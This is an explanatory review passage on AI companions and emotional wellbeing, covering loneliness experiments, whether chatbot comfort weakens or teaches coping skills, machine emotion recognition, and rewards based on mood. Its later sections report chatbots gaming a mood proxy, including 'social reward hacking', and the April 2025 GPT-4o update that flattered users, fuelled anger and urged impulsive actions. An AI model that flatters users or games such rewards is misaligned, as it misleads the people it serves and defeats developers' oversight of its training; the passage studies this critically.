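| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 → 28.8 | 45.1 → 36.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 → 46.1 | 61.2 → 63.7 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by about as much as a conversation with a stranger did. The evidence that it works better than YouTube is weaker. The drop in loneliness after watching YouTube narrowly missed statistical significance in a small group, and the reported tests compare each group's loneliness before and after, rather than comparing the chatbot's effect with YouTube's.

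People underestimated how much better the chatbot would make them feel, by about nine points. They also underestimated YouTube by about eight, so the error may have little to do with AI. Their forecasts for talking to a person and for doing nothing were roughly right. The researchers recruited 601 people and excluded more than half, mostly for failing a confusing question about the study's procedure, but the results held when they included those people.

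A larger experiment with 1,381 people examined why the chatbot helped. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a conversation with a caring companion, by 2.1 after one with an assistant that avoided emotional replies, and not at all after one with a bot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage than its conversational competence did. De Freitas and his co-authors suggest that people may underestimate chatbots because they don't believe a machine can understand or support them.

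The one-week study found weaker evidence that people underestimate how much talking to a chatbot reduces loneliness. For 15 minutes every day, 314 people talked to a chatbot, while 362 only reported their loneliness, and 246 looked at a screenshot of the app and predicted how a week of conversations would affect loneliness. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points per conversation, compared with a predicted 4.4. But the difference wasn't significant on any single day or in the main analysis. It was significant only when the researchers pooled all seven days, in a test that appears to have treated each person's daily ratings as coming from different people. The study ran in April 2024, a year after the shorter one, and the researchers think ChatGPT's popularity may have raised people's expectations in between. If so, the underestimate may be even smaller by now.

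### Why the error matters, and what a week can't show

If people expect too little comfort from AI, some lonely people may never try something that would make an evening easier. When De Freitas and his co-authors asked 42 people which technologies they used to cope with loneliness, nobody mentioned an AI companion. The more common worry is that people expect too much comfort from AI and rely on it too heavily.

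But someone who underestimates a chatbot can find out after one conversation, and the surprise may be part of the appeal. Heffner and colleagues found that people were happier after chats that turned more positive than their openings suggested. People who expect little from the whole experience might get a similar lift, but only until they learn what to expect. In the one-week study, loneliness fell most sharply on the first day, so a user who had underestimated the chatbot could end up overestimating it if she judged it by that day alone.

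The study also can't show that the chatbot made people's days less lonely. It compared the control group's daily ratings with ratings that chatbot users gave just after a conversation, when relief should be greatest. Over the week, loneliness fell at least as fast in the control group as it did among chatbot users. A week is also too short to reveal slower effects, such as people going out less. In the month-long French trial, people assigned to personal conversations with AI ended up lonelier than the controls. Someone could therefore underestimate how much a chatbot will help right after a conversation but overestimate how much it will help over several months.

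AI use might also distort what people expect from talking to each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that this effect occurs over time with an AI that flatters and agrees too readily. In one of its experiments, people discussed a personal situation with either a flattering or a neutral AI, then estimated how much effort a conversation with someone they knew would take. A user who overestimates that effort may not phone her sister, and so won't discover that the call would have been easy.

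### Designers make forecasts too

One argument for letting users choose how they want to feel is that they know best what will be good for them. People's errors in predicting their feelings weaken this argument, especially for choices about long periods. A user who asks for comfort every evening until she is over a missed promotion is relying on a prediction of how long that will take, and she probably overestimates it.

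Even if a user mispredicts what will make her feel better, it doesn't follow that the designers should choose for her. Researchers have found the impact bias in students, voters, professors, sports fans and medical patients, according to *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, and there is no obvious reason why software designers would be immune. They may be especially prone to focalism, because they spend their working days thinking about the conversation, while the user spends most of her day on other things. They also know nothing about her manager or her sister. If she chooses badly, she can notice and change her mind, whereas a bad default affects everyone who uses the assistant, and the designers may never hear about it.

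Designers may have one advantage. People who have been through something can be a better guide to how it will feel than imagination is, and a company could ask thousands of users how they felt a month after a setback at work. If most of them felt much better by then, an assistant could tell the employee so and let her decide what to do with the information. A company that asks for ratings only at the end of each conversation would not have this evidence, and its designers would be guessing about next month just as she is.

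### Ways to correct a forecast

An assistant could show users how their past predictions compared with their later mood ratings. Suppose that after each of her last four bad days at work, the employee predicted a mood of about 3 out of 10 by the weekend, then rated it 6, 5, 7 and 6. Seeing those numbers might persuade her that this weekend will be bearable too. Her ratings would reflect her ability to recover and the other events of those weeks, both of which people leave out of their forecasts. But the record takes months to build, and it could mislead her if this setback is much worse than the earlier ones.

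The assistant would also have to show the right ratings. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton thesis, analysed the conversations of 52 people from the three-week Replika trial and found no correlation between what users preferred and their well-being. A sample that small could miss a modest link, but a list of the chats a user enjoyed most would still be a poor guide to which ones helped. Ratings of how she felt the next morning, including after evenings when she didn't use the assistant, would be more useful.

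Short trials of different styles would give her a fairer comparison, and she wouldn't have to imagine how each one would feel. With her permission, the assistant could choose at random each evening between offering sympathy and helping her plan, then ask about her mood the next day. But moods vary for many other reasons. If her morning ratings typically vary by about two points from day to day, she would need roughly 63 evenings of each style to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, or 16 of each to detect a two-point difference. The results of a trial lasting a few days would mostly reflect chance and novelty, though she could still find out that she can't stand one of the styles.

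Asking again later is the simplest remedy, and it doesn't depend on anyone's prediction. The assistant could ask on the morning of the meeting whether she still wants to be angry, and ask about longer-term choices after a month. This doesn't show how another style would have worked, and her new answer may partly reflect a taste for AI comfort that she acquired by using it. But it can catch any kind of mistake, including ones nobody thought to look for, and it takes her less than a minute.

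For most users, the assistant should therefore start by asking again. Past ratings become useful once there are enough of them, and trials are worth the trouble mainly when the styles differ a lot. The order of the questions also matters, as the dispute over wording shows. The assistant should ask how the user's month has been in general before it asks, "Have our talks been helping?" If it starts with the talks, the user will think about the talks, and their answer may reveal little about the rest of their life.

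## Whether comfort from an AI weakens or builds people's own skill

A user who talked to her AI assistant most evenings may truthfully say that her month was fine, but her answer doesn't show how she would have managed without it. Two hypotheses make opposite predictions about that. The replacement hypothesis is that relief on demand takes the place of practice, so people who get comfort from an AI become worse at managing their own feelings, or stop improving. The teaching hypothesis is that good support gives people an example they learn from and later follow on their own.

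### Telling the two hypotheses apart

According to the replacement hypothesis, emotion regulation is a skill that people keep up by using it. If the assistant calms the passed-over employee whenever she is angry, she doesn't have to work out why she is angry or decide what to do about it. After a year of this, she may be out of practice. According to the teaching hypothesis, the assistant can instead help her build the skill. For example, it asks what else could explain the decision, she finds the question useful, and after hearing it a dozen times she asks it herself during the team call.

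Both hypotheses could be right about different replies, since a good question gives the user more to copy than "You poor thing" does. They could also be right about different people, because someone who rarely questions their first interpretation has a lot to learn, while someone who already questions it well has more to lose. Both effects may also be small, because people manage their feelings all day and still get plenty of practice if they spend ten minutes with a chatbot.

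Mood ratings from the end of a conversation can't show whether an AI's comfort weakens or builds people's own skill, because we would expect users to feel better in either case. A useful test has to take the AI away. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) shows why, with logic puzzles that participants solved alone, then with AI help available, then alone again. Among people who used the help, performance was 0.22 higher in the middle phase than in the last one on the study's measure of reward rate. Likewise, how calm people feel with an assistant's help may be a poor guide to how well they can calm themselves without it.

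The test also needs weeks of use and a control group. Suppose that after a typical upset, people's negative feelings fall by 0.8 points without help, and that after eight weeks of using an assistant, their unaided drop is 0.9 points. If the drop grew from 0.8 to 1.1 points over the same period in similar people who never used the assistant, the assistant slowed its users' improvement, even though their gain alone would suggest that it had taught them something.

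### One conversation, then a setback alone

Wang (2026), in *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, tested people without the AI, but after only one conversation with it. The 380 participants were adults in Guangzhou, China, with an average age of 25, who had all used conversational AI before. Each described a recent everyday event that had left them feeling disappointed, worried or excluded, then exchanged three messages each way with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

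Wang randomly assigned people to one of two versions of the chatbot. The regulation-oriented version helped users name the feeling, consider another interpretation and choose something to do, much like the first steps of skill-building support. It also emphasised that they could handle the situation. The reassuring version also named the feeling, but then repeatedly soothed users, stressed that it would always be available and encouraged them to return for comfort. It didn't discourage them from talking to other people. Participants found the two versions about equally warm, empathetic and helpful, so a general difference in quality probably doesn't explain the results.

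After a three-minute neutral task, everyone read about a new setback and rated their negative feelings. Without AI help, they wrote down how they would interpret the situation and manage their reaction, then rated their feelings again. Wang counted the fall between the two ratings as unaided recovery. Two raters who didn't know which chatbot a person had used scored the quality of the written answers.

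| Measure | Reassuring chatbot | Regulation-oriented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Relief right after the conversation (points on a 1–7 scale) | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| Recovery from the later setback, without AI (same scale) | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Quality of the written strategy (0–12) | 7.56 | 7.92 |
| Confidence in managing one's own feelings (1–7) | 4.59 | 5.09 |
| Belief that similar relief would require the AI (1–7) | 4.32 | 3.31 |
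| Intention to rely on the AI (1–7) | 3.68 | 3.05 |

Only the difference in immediate relief was small enough to be due to chance. The other differences were clear on average, but the groups overlapped a great deal. If scores are roughly normally distributed and we pick one person at random from each group, the person from the regulation group would recover more than the person from the reassurance group about 65% of the time, and write a better strategy about 58% of the time.

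The promotion example assumed that helping the user think would leave her in a worse mood that night than simply comforting her. The near-equal relief suggests that this may not be true for minor upsets. Given the margin of error, reassurance could have relieved people's feelings by at most about 0.05 points more. A company that compared the two versions only by mood at the end of the conversation would have seen no reason to prefer either, and would have missed the difference in what happened next. These results may not apply to severe distress, because Wang excluded trauma, bereavement and ongoing crises.

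### What Wang's experiment leaves open

Wang had no control group without a chatbot, so the results fit both hypotheses. If people who had never talked to a chatbot would have recovered by 0.71 points, the regulation-oriented version taught people something and the reassuring one did no harm. If they would have recovered by 0.99, the regulation-oriented version taught nothing and the reassuring one set people back. A figure in between would mean that the regulation-oriented version helped and the reassuring one did harm.

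Because that group is missing, we also can't tell how much of the initial relief came from the chatbots. Participants recovered by 0.7 to 1.0 points from the second setback just by writing about it, so some of the 1.6-point recovery after the conversation might have come from describing the event and letting a few minutes pass. The comparison is rough because the first upset came from participants' own lives and the second from a text.

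The second setback was new, but it came only minutes after the conversation and called for the same kind of thinking. The raters scored how well people identified the emotion, reinterpreted the situation, proposed a feasible action and kept a sense of their own agency. Wang had instructed the regulation-oriented chatbot to work on almost exactly those four things, so someone could score well by repeating what they had just practised. Wang therefore calls the result near-transfer, meaning learning that carries over to a similar task. The passed-over employee has a harder task because she has to remember the question weeks later, while her manager is talking and nobody is asking her to write down an interpretation.

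The questionnaires were even closer to what the chatbots had said. One chatbot told people that they could manage their feelings, and soon afterwards they answered a questionnaire about whether they could. When Wang dropped the questions that most directly repeated the chatbots' messages, the differences in confidence, perceived need for the AI and intended reliance shrank by roughly 27% to 34% but didn't disappear. The unaided task is better evidence than any of these three measures.

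The reliance figures need the most caution, because the reassuring chatbot had invited people to return. The invitation, rather than the comfort, may have made them feel more inclined to do so. Participants also made one actual choice at the end, between another AI reply and general written guidance. In the reassurance group 36.8% chose the AI, compared with 27.9% in the regulation group, a difference that chance could explain. Wang doesn't call any of this emotional dependence, which would take much longer to develop.

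Wang fixed the hypotheses and main analyses in advance but kept the plan internal, so outsiders can't check it against a public registration. Another team would also need to repeat the experiment with reassurance that doesn't advertise the chatbot.

### Evidence from longer use

In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 45 university students for 30 days as they practised mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who have great difficulty regulating their emotions. Everyone got the same lessons. One group had only web pages and videos, a second could also talk to a general chatbot, and a third had a chatbot that coached them through scenarios based on their own lives and gave feedback.

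The 42 students who finished also completed a questionnaire about difficulties in regulating emotions, scored from 32 to 160. Scores fell by 6.3 points in the web group, 8.5 in the general chatbot group and 7.1 in the coaching group. The differences between groups were not significant, but with about 14 students in each, only a very large difference would have reached significance. The study had no comparison group without lessons, so the three formats may have been equally useful, or scores may have fallen for an unrelated reason, such as less pressure from coursework. Ye and colleagues also didn't observe how students handled an upset without the AI.

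The coaching chatbot may have helped students keep practising. Students in that group met the target of four sessions in 71% of weeks, compared with 53% in the web group and 42% in the general chatbot group. In an interview, a student who had only the web pages said that reading them wouldn't come to mind during strong emotions. People may be more likely to open a chatbot when they need the skill, but that convenience also makes it easy to rely on the chatbot instead of using the skill themselves.

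A week-long study, *Moodie* (Tsai, Cherng and Liao, 2026), had a similar gap. Its 21 participants, who all had a strong fear of missing out, talked for at least 15 minutes a day to either GPT-4o or Moodie, a chatbot the researchers had designed for this fear. Both groups reported less rumination and self-blame at the end, and Moodie did no better than GPT-4o. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the study can't show that chatbots caused the improvement. The researchers had also selected people with high scores for fear of missing out, and unusually high scores tend to fall anyway.

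In interviews, Moodie's users described something like both hypotheses. One said that Moodie had suggested keeping a journal, which they had not really considered before. That person had picked up a method that works without a chatbot. Another said that when the fear came back, they could go to Moodie "instead of feeling lost". Either journaling or returning to Moodie could lower a rumination score.

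Another way to look for lost skill is to take AI away from people who already use it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States gave up AI assistants for a randomly assigned period of either two weeks or one day. The two-week group's emotional state didn't change significantly compared with the one-day group's, though it might have worsened if AI use had left them unable to cope. Their loneliness fell slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations. Two weeks after the break, they also felt more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations each.

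The gain in competence fits the replacement hypothesis, but it is weak support for a claim about emotions. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work or other practical tasks, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. People may have felt more competent because they had written their own emails. The difference also wasn't there when the break ended, and the people who answered the later survey (about 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group) may not have been typical.

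### Which strategies are worth learning

If an assistant does teach by example, it matters which emotion regulation strategies it demonstrates. Webb, Miles and Sheeran's analysis of earlier experiments provides average effects for many strategies. The table gives these effects in standard deviations, and a positive number means the strategy changed the emotion in the intended direction.

| What people did | Average effect |
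|---|---|
| Took another perspective, such as an onlooker's | 0.45 |
| Reinterpreted the situation | 0.36 |
| Hid the outward signs of the emotion | 0.32 |
| Distracted themselves | 0.27 |
| Reinterpreted the emotion itself | 0.23 |
| Tried not to feel the emotion | −0.04 |
| Tried not to think about the event | −0.12 |
| Concentrated on the feeling or its causes | −0.26 |

Attention strategies had no overall effect in this analysis because distraction helped and concentrating on the feeling made things worse. Hiding an emotion ranks fairly high partly because the analysis counted how emotional people looked as well as how they felt. By these figures, an assistant teaches a user one of the better methods when it shows her how to look at the promotion as an onlooker would. If it keeps asking how angry she is, it could be helping her practise the worst method in the table.

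These figures come mostly from experiments in which researchers told people what to do and measured the effect soon afterwards. They show what a strategy can do when someone uses it, but not whether a person will think of it in the middle of an argument. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), participants were less stressed about a situation after one structured reappraisal session with a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot may therefore be able to lead people through the strategy, but the researchers didn't test whether people could then use it alone.

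In Wang's study, negative feelings after the later setback were about 0.32 standard deviations lower in the regulation group than in the reassurance group, which is close to the average effect of reinterpreting a situation. That is roughly what one would expect if people in the regulation group had repeated what the chatbot had just shown them. The result is believable, and useful if it lasts, but it could occur without any deep change in people's ability.

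### Reliance without loss of skill

People can rely on an assistant more without becoming worse at coping without it. Five-minute experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Participants who had wanted to talk to a human expected less emotional support from an AI than other people did. After talking to one, they rated its support as highly as people who had wanted an AI had expected to. Their ability to regulate emotions can hardly have declined in five minutes, but they had learned that the chatbot was more supportive than they expected, which may be enough to make people turn to it more. Likewise, the growing attachment that Kirk and colleagues measured over a month doesn't show that anyone had lost a skill.

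In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 52 students at a university in Singapore spent five days talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five days writing a journal, in random order, for at least five minutes a day. On a five-point scale of dependency on generative AI, they averaged 2.66 after the chatbot week and 2.61 after the journal week, a difference well within chance. This doesn't rule out a rise in dependency, because the researchers didn't measure it at the start. About half of the students used the chatbot first, and any increase in their dependency could have lasted into the journal week and hidden a difference between the two.

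Ho and colleagues found slightly lower self-esteem after the chatbot week (2.63 against 2.72 on a four-point scale), and suggest this is because journaling prompts more reflection. But self-esteem was the only one of ten well-being measures to differ significantly, and only barely, so the result could easily be due to chance.

In surveys, people who depend more on chatbots also cope less well, which seems to support the replacement hypothesis. Shen, Liu and Yan (2026), in *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, surveyed 395 adult chatbot users recruited in China about chatbot dependence, social anxiety and psychological resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from stress. Dependence and resilience had a correlation of −0.525, which is large for a survey of this kind.

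Most of that correlation disappears when one compares people with similar levels of social anxiety. Anxious people tended to depend more on chatbots (a correlation of 0.623) and to be less resilient (−0.718). With D for dependence, R for resilience and A for anxiety, the remaining link between dependence and resilience is:

β = (r<sub>DR</sub> − r<sub>DA</sub> × r<sub>AR</sub>) / (1 − r<sub>DA</sub>²)

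β = (−0.525 + 0.447) / (1 − 0.388) ≈ −0.13

Among equally anxious people, then, someone whose dependence is one standard deviation higher would typically be only 0.13 standard deviations less resilient, which the researchers regard as a small association. Chatbots may not cause even this difference, because people who recover slowly from stress have more reason to seek help. Adjusting for anxiety could also hide some harm, if depending on chatbots makes people more anxious around others. A survey at one point in time can't distinguish these possibilities. The dependence scale also covered information and everyday decisions, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone turns to a chatbot for comfort.

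### Whether reliance amounts to addiction

Some researchers describe addiction to chatbots, not only reliance on them. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research in which some people showed addictive patterns of chatbot use that affected their daily lives. The researchers think chatbot design may be partly to blame. According to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, many studies borrow criteria from other behavioural addictions, such as withdrawal and a growing need for more. But there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots.

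Psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues go further in questioning this language. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that they reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that none of the evidence amounted to true attachment or a distinct addiction. In psychology, an attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay near, turns to in distress, feels secure enough with to explore the world, and misses when apart. Liking a chatbot or using it often doesn't meet that standard. Problematic use means losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or carrying on despite harm.

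The review is a useful check on terminology, but it can't rule out serious problems. It isn't exhaustive, partly because the original search records were lost. A few people may have lost control of their chatbot use even if the published studies don't establish a new disorder. The damage to their sleep, work or friendships is reason enough for concern, whatever clinicians call the problem.

People's distress when they lose a chatbot is also weak evidence of lost skill. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* reviews research on what happens when a company changes or removes an AI companion. In one study, researchers interviewed 25 Replika users over time and found that updates and technical glitches could damage users' trust and set off grief. This grief shows how much the companion mattered to them, but it doesn't show that they had become less capable. To detect lost skill, researchers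 would need to find that these users cope worse with other upsets than they did before they had the companion.

### The trial that is missing

The best-supported finding so far is that a short conversation about how to handle a minor upset can comfort people about as well as reassurance does, and leave them slightly better at a similar exercise a few minutes later. No study described here shows that weeks of comfort from an AI weaken or strengthen people's ability to regulate their emotions.

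A trial could test whether comfort from an AI weakens or builds people's own skill by randomly assigning them to one of four groups for eight weeks. One group would use a reassuring chatbot that never invites them back, and another would use one that helps them regulate their own emotions. A third would learn the same strategies through written exercises without AI, and the last would live as usual. Everyone would go without AI assistants for two weeks before the trial and two weeks after it. During those periods, a phone app would ask several times a day whether anything had upset them, how strongly they felt about it, and how they felt an hour later. Seeking support from other people, such as by phoning a sister, would count as coping.

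Such a trial is practical. Zhao and colleagues blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks, so researchers can enforce the break. The first few days might be unusually hard for people who miss their chatbot, so the second week would be a better test of skill. The researchers would need about 400 people in each group, or 1,600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, plus extra people to allow for dropouts. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial and the French trial of personal conversations with AI were both larger.

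If the replacement hypothesis is right about reassurance, people who used the reassuring chatbot would recover from upsets more slowly at the end of the study than people who had lived as usual. If the teaching hypothesis is right about regulation-oriented support, people who used that chatbot would recover faster than those who had lived as usual. If people who did the written exercises recovered just as fast, the benefit would come from the strategies rather than the AI, and a worksheet could teach them without the risk that people would miss the chatbot when they no longer had it.

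## What happens when a system measures feelings and is trained on them

A company would need months to find out whether its assistant leaves people better able to cope, but it could estimate each user's mood within seconds and train the assistant to raise that estimate. The benefit to users would depend on how well a machine can tell what people feel, and on what an assistant learns when its reward only partly reflects how they are doing.

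### Reading faces

Technology companies have sold software on the assumption that each emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and found that people make the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but not reliably. In one analysis they discuss, which combined 47 studies with 3,599 participants, the expected expression appeared in only about 19% of emotional episodes. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, eight smiled in the way that supposedly marks real happiness, all while interacting with someone.

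An assistant has to infer the feeling from the face, so it also matters how often people scowl when they aren't angry. Most studies didn't report this. Suppose a user is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 20 of those 100. If she also scowls in 5% of the other 900 moments, perhaps because she is concentrating, that adds 45 scowls. She would be angry during only 20 of her 65 scowls, or 31%.

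Newer models are good at judging which emotions a face appears to show. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, tested eleven models that can interpret images, using 2,500 portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. Agreement was scored so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the five emotions the experts agreed about most, the models agreed with an individual expert at 0.553 on average, compared with 0.468 between two experts. In an earlier test, many models had done no better than guessing, largely because the prompt demanded exactly 25 emotions for every face.

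But an image generator had made the portraits, so there were no real feelings for the models to identify. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) reports that GPT-4o beat the average person at naming mental states from photographs of eyes, but the usual version of that test uses posed faces.

Real viewers are harder to read. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 148 Korean adults watched video clips while software scored their facial expressions. The scores tracked people's own ratings of joy well, but tracked their ratings of sadness weakly or not at all. During sad clips, the typical viewer rated their sadness at 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 9. The software's typical score for negative expressions was 0.18 on a logarithmic scale, almost the same as the 0.17 it gave during neutral clips. The viewers were alone, and people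 may show more emotion in company. The researchers excluded seven people whose faces the software misread, for example by mistaking make-up or eyebrow shape for sadness.

### Reading voices and words

Developers often train emotion software on the judgements of outside observers, which are easier to collect than people's own reports. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) used 273 recorded monologues to test what such software learns. The speakers had rated their own feelings straight after each monologue. The table shows how closely the software's ratings matched those of the observers and the speakers, where 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison is rough because the observers rated short segments, while the speakers rated whole monologues.

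| What the software estimated | Agreement with observers | Agreement with the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal, from the voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Valence, from the voice | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Valence, from the words | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The software had learned what excitement sounds like to a listener, which was almost unrelated to how stirred up the speakers felt. Human observers did no better, with agreement of −0.04 for arousal and 0.30 for valence. Estimates of valence were much more accurate when speakers talked about something that mattered to them, and a language model's agreement reached 0.8 for the most personally significant monologues. This result needs confirming because the same model had decided which monologues were significant. However, it fits the PAIR trial, in which the system estimated valence fairly accurately when people described events from their own day.

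Training on people's own reports helps somewhat. *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026) used 12,285 short phone recordings from 934 young adults in the United States, who also rated how they felt. For speakers outside the training data, predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for arousal and 0.24 for sadness. At 0.37, a system comparing two recordings would pick the more contented moment about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the information was in the words. Standard measures of pitch, rhythm and loudness reached only 0.15 for contentment, though the researchers had asked people to talk about their thoughts and feelings, which favours words over tone.

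Written text is also a limited measure of feelings. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, 729 in total. Language models from 2024 found about half of the emotions the writers had named, and about 38% of the emotions the models proposed were correct. Human readers found fewer, between 24% and 29%. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), language models given no examples correctly identified the emotions people had disclosed at most 40% of the time. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found that outside readers of customer service chats sometimes judged a customer to be neutral when the customer reported annoyance.

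Video doesn't necessarily help. The models in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) judged the sentiment of parliamentary speeches less accurately from video than from transcripts. On present evidence, an assistant can make a useful guess at how good or bad someone feels when they write about something important to them. It is much less likely to judge correctly how agitated they are, or to detect a feeling they don't mention.

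### The case against sensing feelings

Some critics think machines should stay out of people's feelings altogether. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers should not take over human roles that depend on respect, understanding and love, even if they could. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research centre, called for a ban on emotion recognition in important decisions about people's lives. In 2021 the European Union's data protection authorities recommended prohibiting AI that infers emotions, with narrow exceptions such as some uses in health care. Barrett and colleagues had cited Microsoft's emotion-reading service as an example of the old assumption about faces. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature.

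Critics object partly because the technology doesn't work well enough. An assistant that mistakes concentration for anger may try to soothe someone who is fine. Better sensors would fix this but be more intrusive. If the passed-over employee says she is all right because she doesn't want to discuss the promotion, an assistant that detects the anger in her voice takes away her choice not to discuss it. The company behind it would also know when she was upset, and so when she might be most willing to pay for longer conversations.

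Defenders of affect-sensing assistants reply that a chatbot can't avoid responding to emotion. If someone writes "I'm furious", sympathy, a list of tips and a change of subject will each affect how she feels. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT led the model to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and it did so without a camera or emotion detector.

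Even neutrality is hard to achieve. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people who described a conflict often took a neutral reply as agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, the researchers had to run each of the neutral chatbot's replies through the model a second time to remove validating language.

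This is a good argument against making chatbots ignore emotion, but it doesn't justify every kind of sensing. An assistant that answers "I'm furious" with sympathy is using something the user chose to tell it. Inferring fury from her pulse, storing that inference and training on it are further steps, and a company can respond to what users say without taking them. Since faces and voices seem to add little information beyond words, an assistant that left the camera off and asked the user how she felt would probably lose little accuracy.

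### Training on a mood score

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely, as OpenAI explains. If the reward is a mood score, it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers care about. Training then strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the user feel better.

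Suppose a program estimates a user's mood from her last few messages. Comforting her would raise the estimate. Changing the subject to her holiday would also raise it, because people write more cheerfully about holidays. Asking her to finish by naming one good thing about her day might raise it too.

The average could also rise because unhappy people leave. If 80 of 100 users have a mood of 7 out of 10 and the other 20 have a mood of 3, the true average is 6.2. If the assistant irritates those 20 so much that they quit before giving a rating, the recorded average is 7.0, though nobody feels better. Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for the same problem when the system raises its score by changing what the user wants or believes.

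A designer could reward other outcomes as well as mood. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for three replies to the passed-over employee, on the three outcomes that matter most in her case.

| Reply | Mood now | Closeness to the state she wants | Coping later without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy, then a film | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Help writing two questions for the manager | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Asking what else could explain the decision | 4 | 5 | 9 |

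The designer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The highest total in each row below is in bold.

| Weights for mood, chosen state and coping | Film | Two questions | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | **7.1** | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| One third each | 5.0 | **6.3** | 6.0 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 4.6 | 6.2 | **7.2** |
| 20%, 20%, 60%, with poor estimates of the last two | **6.1** | 5.9 | 6.0 |

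In the first three rows, which option wins depends on what the designer values. The film wins if mood gets more than about 54% of the weight and the other two outcomes split the rest equally.

The last row uses the same weights as the one above it, but the film moves from last place to first. Here the system measures mood perfectly but has to predict the other two outcomes from the conversation, which contains little information about them, so its predictions for every reply are close to the average. They are only a fifth as far from the average as the true scores, so the asking reply's 9 for coping becomes 6.9 and the film's 4 becomes 5.9. Mood is then the only outcome on which the replies still differ much, and it determines the ranking despite its 20% weight. A company could sincerely give most of the weight to long-term coping and still end up with an assistant that recommends films.

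Random errors are less of a problem. In the row with equal weights, the two questions score a third of a point higher than asking. If each total had a random error with a standard deviation of 1, a single comparison would put them in the wrong order about 41% of the time. With averages from 100 conversations of each kind, that would fall to less than 1%. More conversations wouldn't correct the last row, because the program still couldn't measure how she copes next month.

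### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a chatbot learning the wrong behavior involved users' approval, which is related to mood but not the same. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

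OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks users' feedback probably made the problem worse, because it can favour agreeable answers. As in the example of the three replies, changing the weights changed which kind of reply scored highest.

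OpenAI released the new version even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it.

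*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces the company's first statement, in which it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The account is credible, since it doesn't flatter the company, but it is tentative. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the ratings caused. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings look good.

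### What flattery does to people

Sycophancy extends beyond one update. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

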